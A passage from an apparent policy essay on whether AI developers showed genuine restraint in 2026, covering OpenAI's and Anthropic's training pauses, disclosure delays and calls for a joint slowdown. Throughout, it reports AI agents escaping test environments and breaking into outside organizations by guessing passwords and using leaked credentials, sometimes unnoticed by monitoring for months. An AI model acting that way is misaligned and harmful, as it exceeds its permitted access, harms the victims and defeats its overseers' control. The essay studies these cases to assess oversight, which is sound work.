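Holding back the model is better evidence of a norm than the August pause. As far as is known, the model had not attacked anyone, and the decision left OpenAI without an improved product for about seven weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) dates the release of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it confirmed the decision a day before industry leaders met President Trump. Jain also referred to a "bar" without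 naming a rule in the framework, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether GPT-6.2 met the same bar.

### Anthropic's disclosure and its November delay

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations during tests. It had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and declined to name the victims, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The runs went back as far as April, so Anthropic's routine monitoring had missed some of the break-ins for months. At the end of August, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had removed the pledge to pause from its policy in February.

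Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed voluntary steps the company had taken towards the rules he wanted governments to adopt. Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, and it delayed the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*) and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

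According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic was also moving technical staff to safety and security work and building computing systems to better protect its model weights. It also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Scripps News also reports a pause in general releases, but the passage StanislavKrym quotes concerns pretraining, and Anthropic had released new models during the autumn.

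Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead. OpenAI's 11-day pause would use up about an eighth.

The delay is less dramatic given Anthropic's recent speed. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all progress for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier speed. Anthropic is delaying only pretraining, so it may lose even less. However, it had invited METR to look at its data, and it accepted publication of a finding that made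 its call for a slowdown look awkward.

The November delay is the closest 2026 case to a developer holding back without outside pressure. No incident forced it, Anthropic's policy did not require it, and the company had become answerable to public shareholders only 11 days before the essay.

There are still reasons for caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally, so the company had something to gain from visible restraint. Anthropic had told prospective shareholders in October about a delay to a powerful model, possibly the same one, and had confirmed the pretraining delay to Axios by 24 November. Its shares rose nearly 16% on the day the essay came out. Outsiders also can't check whether the new computing systems would have been ready in November, and if not, part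 of the delay was ordinary engineering.

### How quickly the companies told outsiders

A company can stop a dangerous activity without telling anyone, so disclosure is a separate test from holding back. The Preparedness Framework promises information about test results and safeguards for major releases, but its section on public disclosure doesn't mention accidents. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers reporting of critical safety incidents, but California officials had decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the law's threshold. Developers therefore had considerable freedom over when to disclose most of the incidents below.

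| Incident | When it happened | When it came out | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July | 21 July | OpenAI announced it after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion |
| Claude breaks into three organizations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed its own past tests |
| Meta's Muse breaks into a company | Not public | 5 August | Meta disclosed it, and an outside testing company was involved |
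| OpenAI's agents and Australia's Medicare system | Known to OpenAI in August | 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | 18 September | Google confirmed it after a newspaper inquiry |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | About 20 September | Late September | OpenAI disclosed it |

Anthropic did best among the companies whose models broke into other organizations. It searched for incidents that might have stayed hidden, then published what it found. OpenAI's announcement probably made the search more urgent, but Anthropic could have kept the findings private.

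Google did worst. According to KTVU, it disclosed the May break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. It isn't clear when Google learned of the break-ins, so it may have been slow to detect them, slow to disclose them, or both. But disclosure prompted by a reporter is weak evidence that a company has a norm of disclosing.

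Meta's case is harder to classify. Meta said that a misconfiguration in a test run by the start-up Irregular had allowed Muse to reach the internet. Since another company was involved, Meta couldn't rely on keeping the incident secret. Its disclosure also came less than a week after Anthropic's. Anthropic's openness may have made silence look improper to Meta, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect in a norm cascade. It may also have led Meta to expect questions from reporters soon.

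The Medicare case shows that OpenAI was sometimes slow to tell those affected. OpenAI reportedly knew about the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of 10 to 40 days. An agency that doesn't know about an intrusion can't change its passwords or check what was taken. New York's coming 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents might not cover such a case, but it suggests what legislators consider prompt. The attorney general's complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, which may refer to this case.

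By late October OpenAI had privately informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but the public knows few of the details. OpenAI may be respecting the victims' wishes, since few organizations want to publicize a break-in. Still, outsiders need a list of dates to calculate how quickly it reports incidents, and that list could leave out the victims' names.

Outsiders also find some incidents themselves. On 28 September the evaluator Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

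There is little evidence about xAI. KTVU's list of incidents includes none involving its models, and xAI doesn't seem to have announced a safety pause in 2026. It may have had no serious incidents, or it may not have looked for them or reported them. Its earlier conduct isn't encouraging. Gallagher reports that xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, then released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49% against a limit of 50%. The narrow margin could be a coincidence, but it could also mean that xAI aims only to get just under the limit.

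### Restraint or damage control?

The table below applies the five questions to the main cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to stop or slow down.

| Case | What the framework required | Main cost of holding back | Did outsiders know? | What the developer did | Did it cite the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early signs of escapes, OpenAI, before the July attack | Security controls, with unclear rules for tests | Testing time | Apparently not | Missed them or failed to act | No |
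| After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, July and August | No pause | Two weeks of training, and longer for the largest run | Yes | Paused, then resumed by 28 August | Partly, but said it was going beyond it |
| Possible Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI, 7 August | A halt at Critical until standards existed | Delay to a major product | Apparently not | Paused some work, released Astra on 3 September | Yes |
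| Escape of a research model, OpenAI, September | No clear rule | 11 days of training | Apparently not | Paused, resumed on 1 October | Apparently not |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, September | Sufficient safeguards before release | About seven weeks without a new version | Apparently not | Shelved the model | No, only "the bar" |
| Break-ins during tests, Anthropic, July and August | No pause | Several weeks of some tests and training | Apparently not | Disclosed them, then halted some work | Apparently not |
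| Next model, Anthropic, November | No pause | At least six weeks | There was no specific incident | Delayed pretraining until January | No, only "a higher standard" |

One argument that the developers hold a norm of restraint is that no law ordered any of these pauses. OpenAI interrupted its most important training twice in about two months and held back a finished model. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks without an incident prompting it to. Both companies were competing for customers and investors at the time, and neither waited for the other to pause first.

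The pauses also ended when the companies believed they had fixed the problem, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work, so their short length is not, by itself, evidence that the companies were insincere.

A sceptic would argue that the developers learned that visible recklessness now had serious consequences for them, and accepted a few weeks of delay in return for some safety and goodwill. The sceptic would point to the order of events. OpenAI carried on when its models first broke out of their test environments, then paused after one of the break-outs became a public scandal. Legislators held hearings, and by November California was suing the company. Anthropic's November delay followed its own break-ins and public criticism.

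The order of events doesn't show whether staff became more careful because of the publicity, since the July attack also brought new information. Staff might previously have thought an escape was a nuisance that would stay inside the company, but after the attack they knew it could harm other people. Employees who sincerely cared about safety would also have become more careful, even without press coverage.

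The sceptical account explains OpenAI's August pause at least as well as a norm does. It explains the September pause less well, since nobody outside the company seems to have noticed that escape. It also doesn't easily explain the size of Anthropic's November delay, because a smaller gesture might have pleased the critics nearly as much. But the release of Astra is evidence against a strong norm of holding back. OpenAI had a written duty to halt, interpreted it so that it had no effect, and released a model that was harder to monitor than the one before.

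These cases should carry less weight than the same number of unrelated cases, because most of OpenAI's restraint came from reforms it made in a short period after one attack. Observers also can't see every launch that the developers should have delayed. In November Axios interviewed more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Exame. Employees said that unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests, and that the companies might never release some of them. The companies were discussing whether to keep such models inside their laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, but had announced neither. Keeping a model in the laboratory would not necessarily make it safe, since the July attack came from inside a laboratory.

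Developers referred less to their written frameworks as the year went on. In early August OpenAI cited a rule and a threshold. By late September it spoke of a bar, and in November Anthropic spoke of a higher standard. This may mean that restraint no longer depends on a document, as one would expect of an internalized norm. But it also leaves the developers free to decide each time how much restraint is enough. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, outsiders will have little besides its word that the model met the higher standard, unless the evaluators working inside the company can check.

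### What calls for a joint slowdown imply

On 12 September, between the release of Astra and OpenAI's second pause, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. He also called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI. Within about two months, METR had started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI had signed its agreements with four evaluators.

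OpenAI had been making similar arguments. When it announced the August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate "this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". In November he proposed limiting the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them.

A call like this is hard to interpret because a company can make it for different reasons. In a hypothetical example, a company scores three outcomes: 3 points if every developer holds back, 1 if they all race, and 0 if it holds back alone. It therefore races as long as its rivals do, but would prefer that everyone held back.

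Suppose the same company assigns 2 points to racing while its rivals hold back. It would keep an agreement to slow down, because it assigns 3 points to a joint slowdown. If it assigned 4 points to racing while its rivals hold back, it would break the agreement. Game theorists call the first situation an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The company sincerely calls for a joint slowdown in both, so the call doesn't show whether it would keep the agreement.

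The call suggests that the company has not internalized an unconditional norm of holding back, at least for delays long enough for it to lose its position. A company with that norm would rather hold back alone than race with everyone else. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also wanted laws that would block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Anthropic seems willing to delay for several weeks on its own, but it wants a binding rule for everyone before it accepts an open-ended delay.

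Embedded evaluators could help distinguish a company that would keep an agreement from one that would cheat. Cheating is harder when outsiders can watch, so a company planning to cheat would have less reason to invite evaluators, although it might still accept a few whose findings it thought it could manage. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is the sort of information rivals would need to trust a joint slowdown.

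Amodei calls his own theory of how safe practices spread a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This makes him a norm entrepreneur, but his method relies on rivals calculating that the practice will help them compete for staff. Habit may later turn such a practice into a norm. However, the method works best for practices that recruits can see and that hurt a company less than losing good candidates would, and an open-ended pause might well hurt more.

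In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had already delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

A rule of holding back one's own model until it is ready, whatever competitors do, is closer to an internalized norm than a promise to slow down if everyone else does, even though it looks less cautious and would be convenient for a company trying to catch up. But it is hard to believe that Meta has such a rule. Like the other leading developers, it weakened its commitment to a unilateral pause, and outsiders mostly have to rely on Zuckerberg's account of why the model was late.
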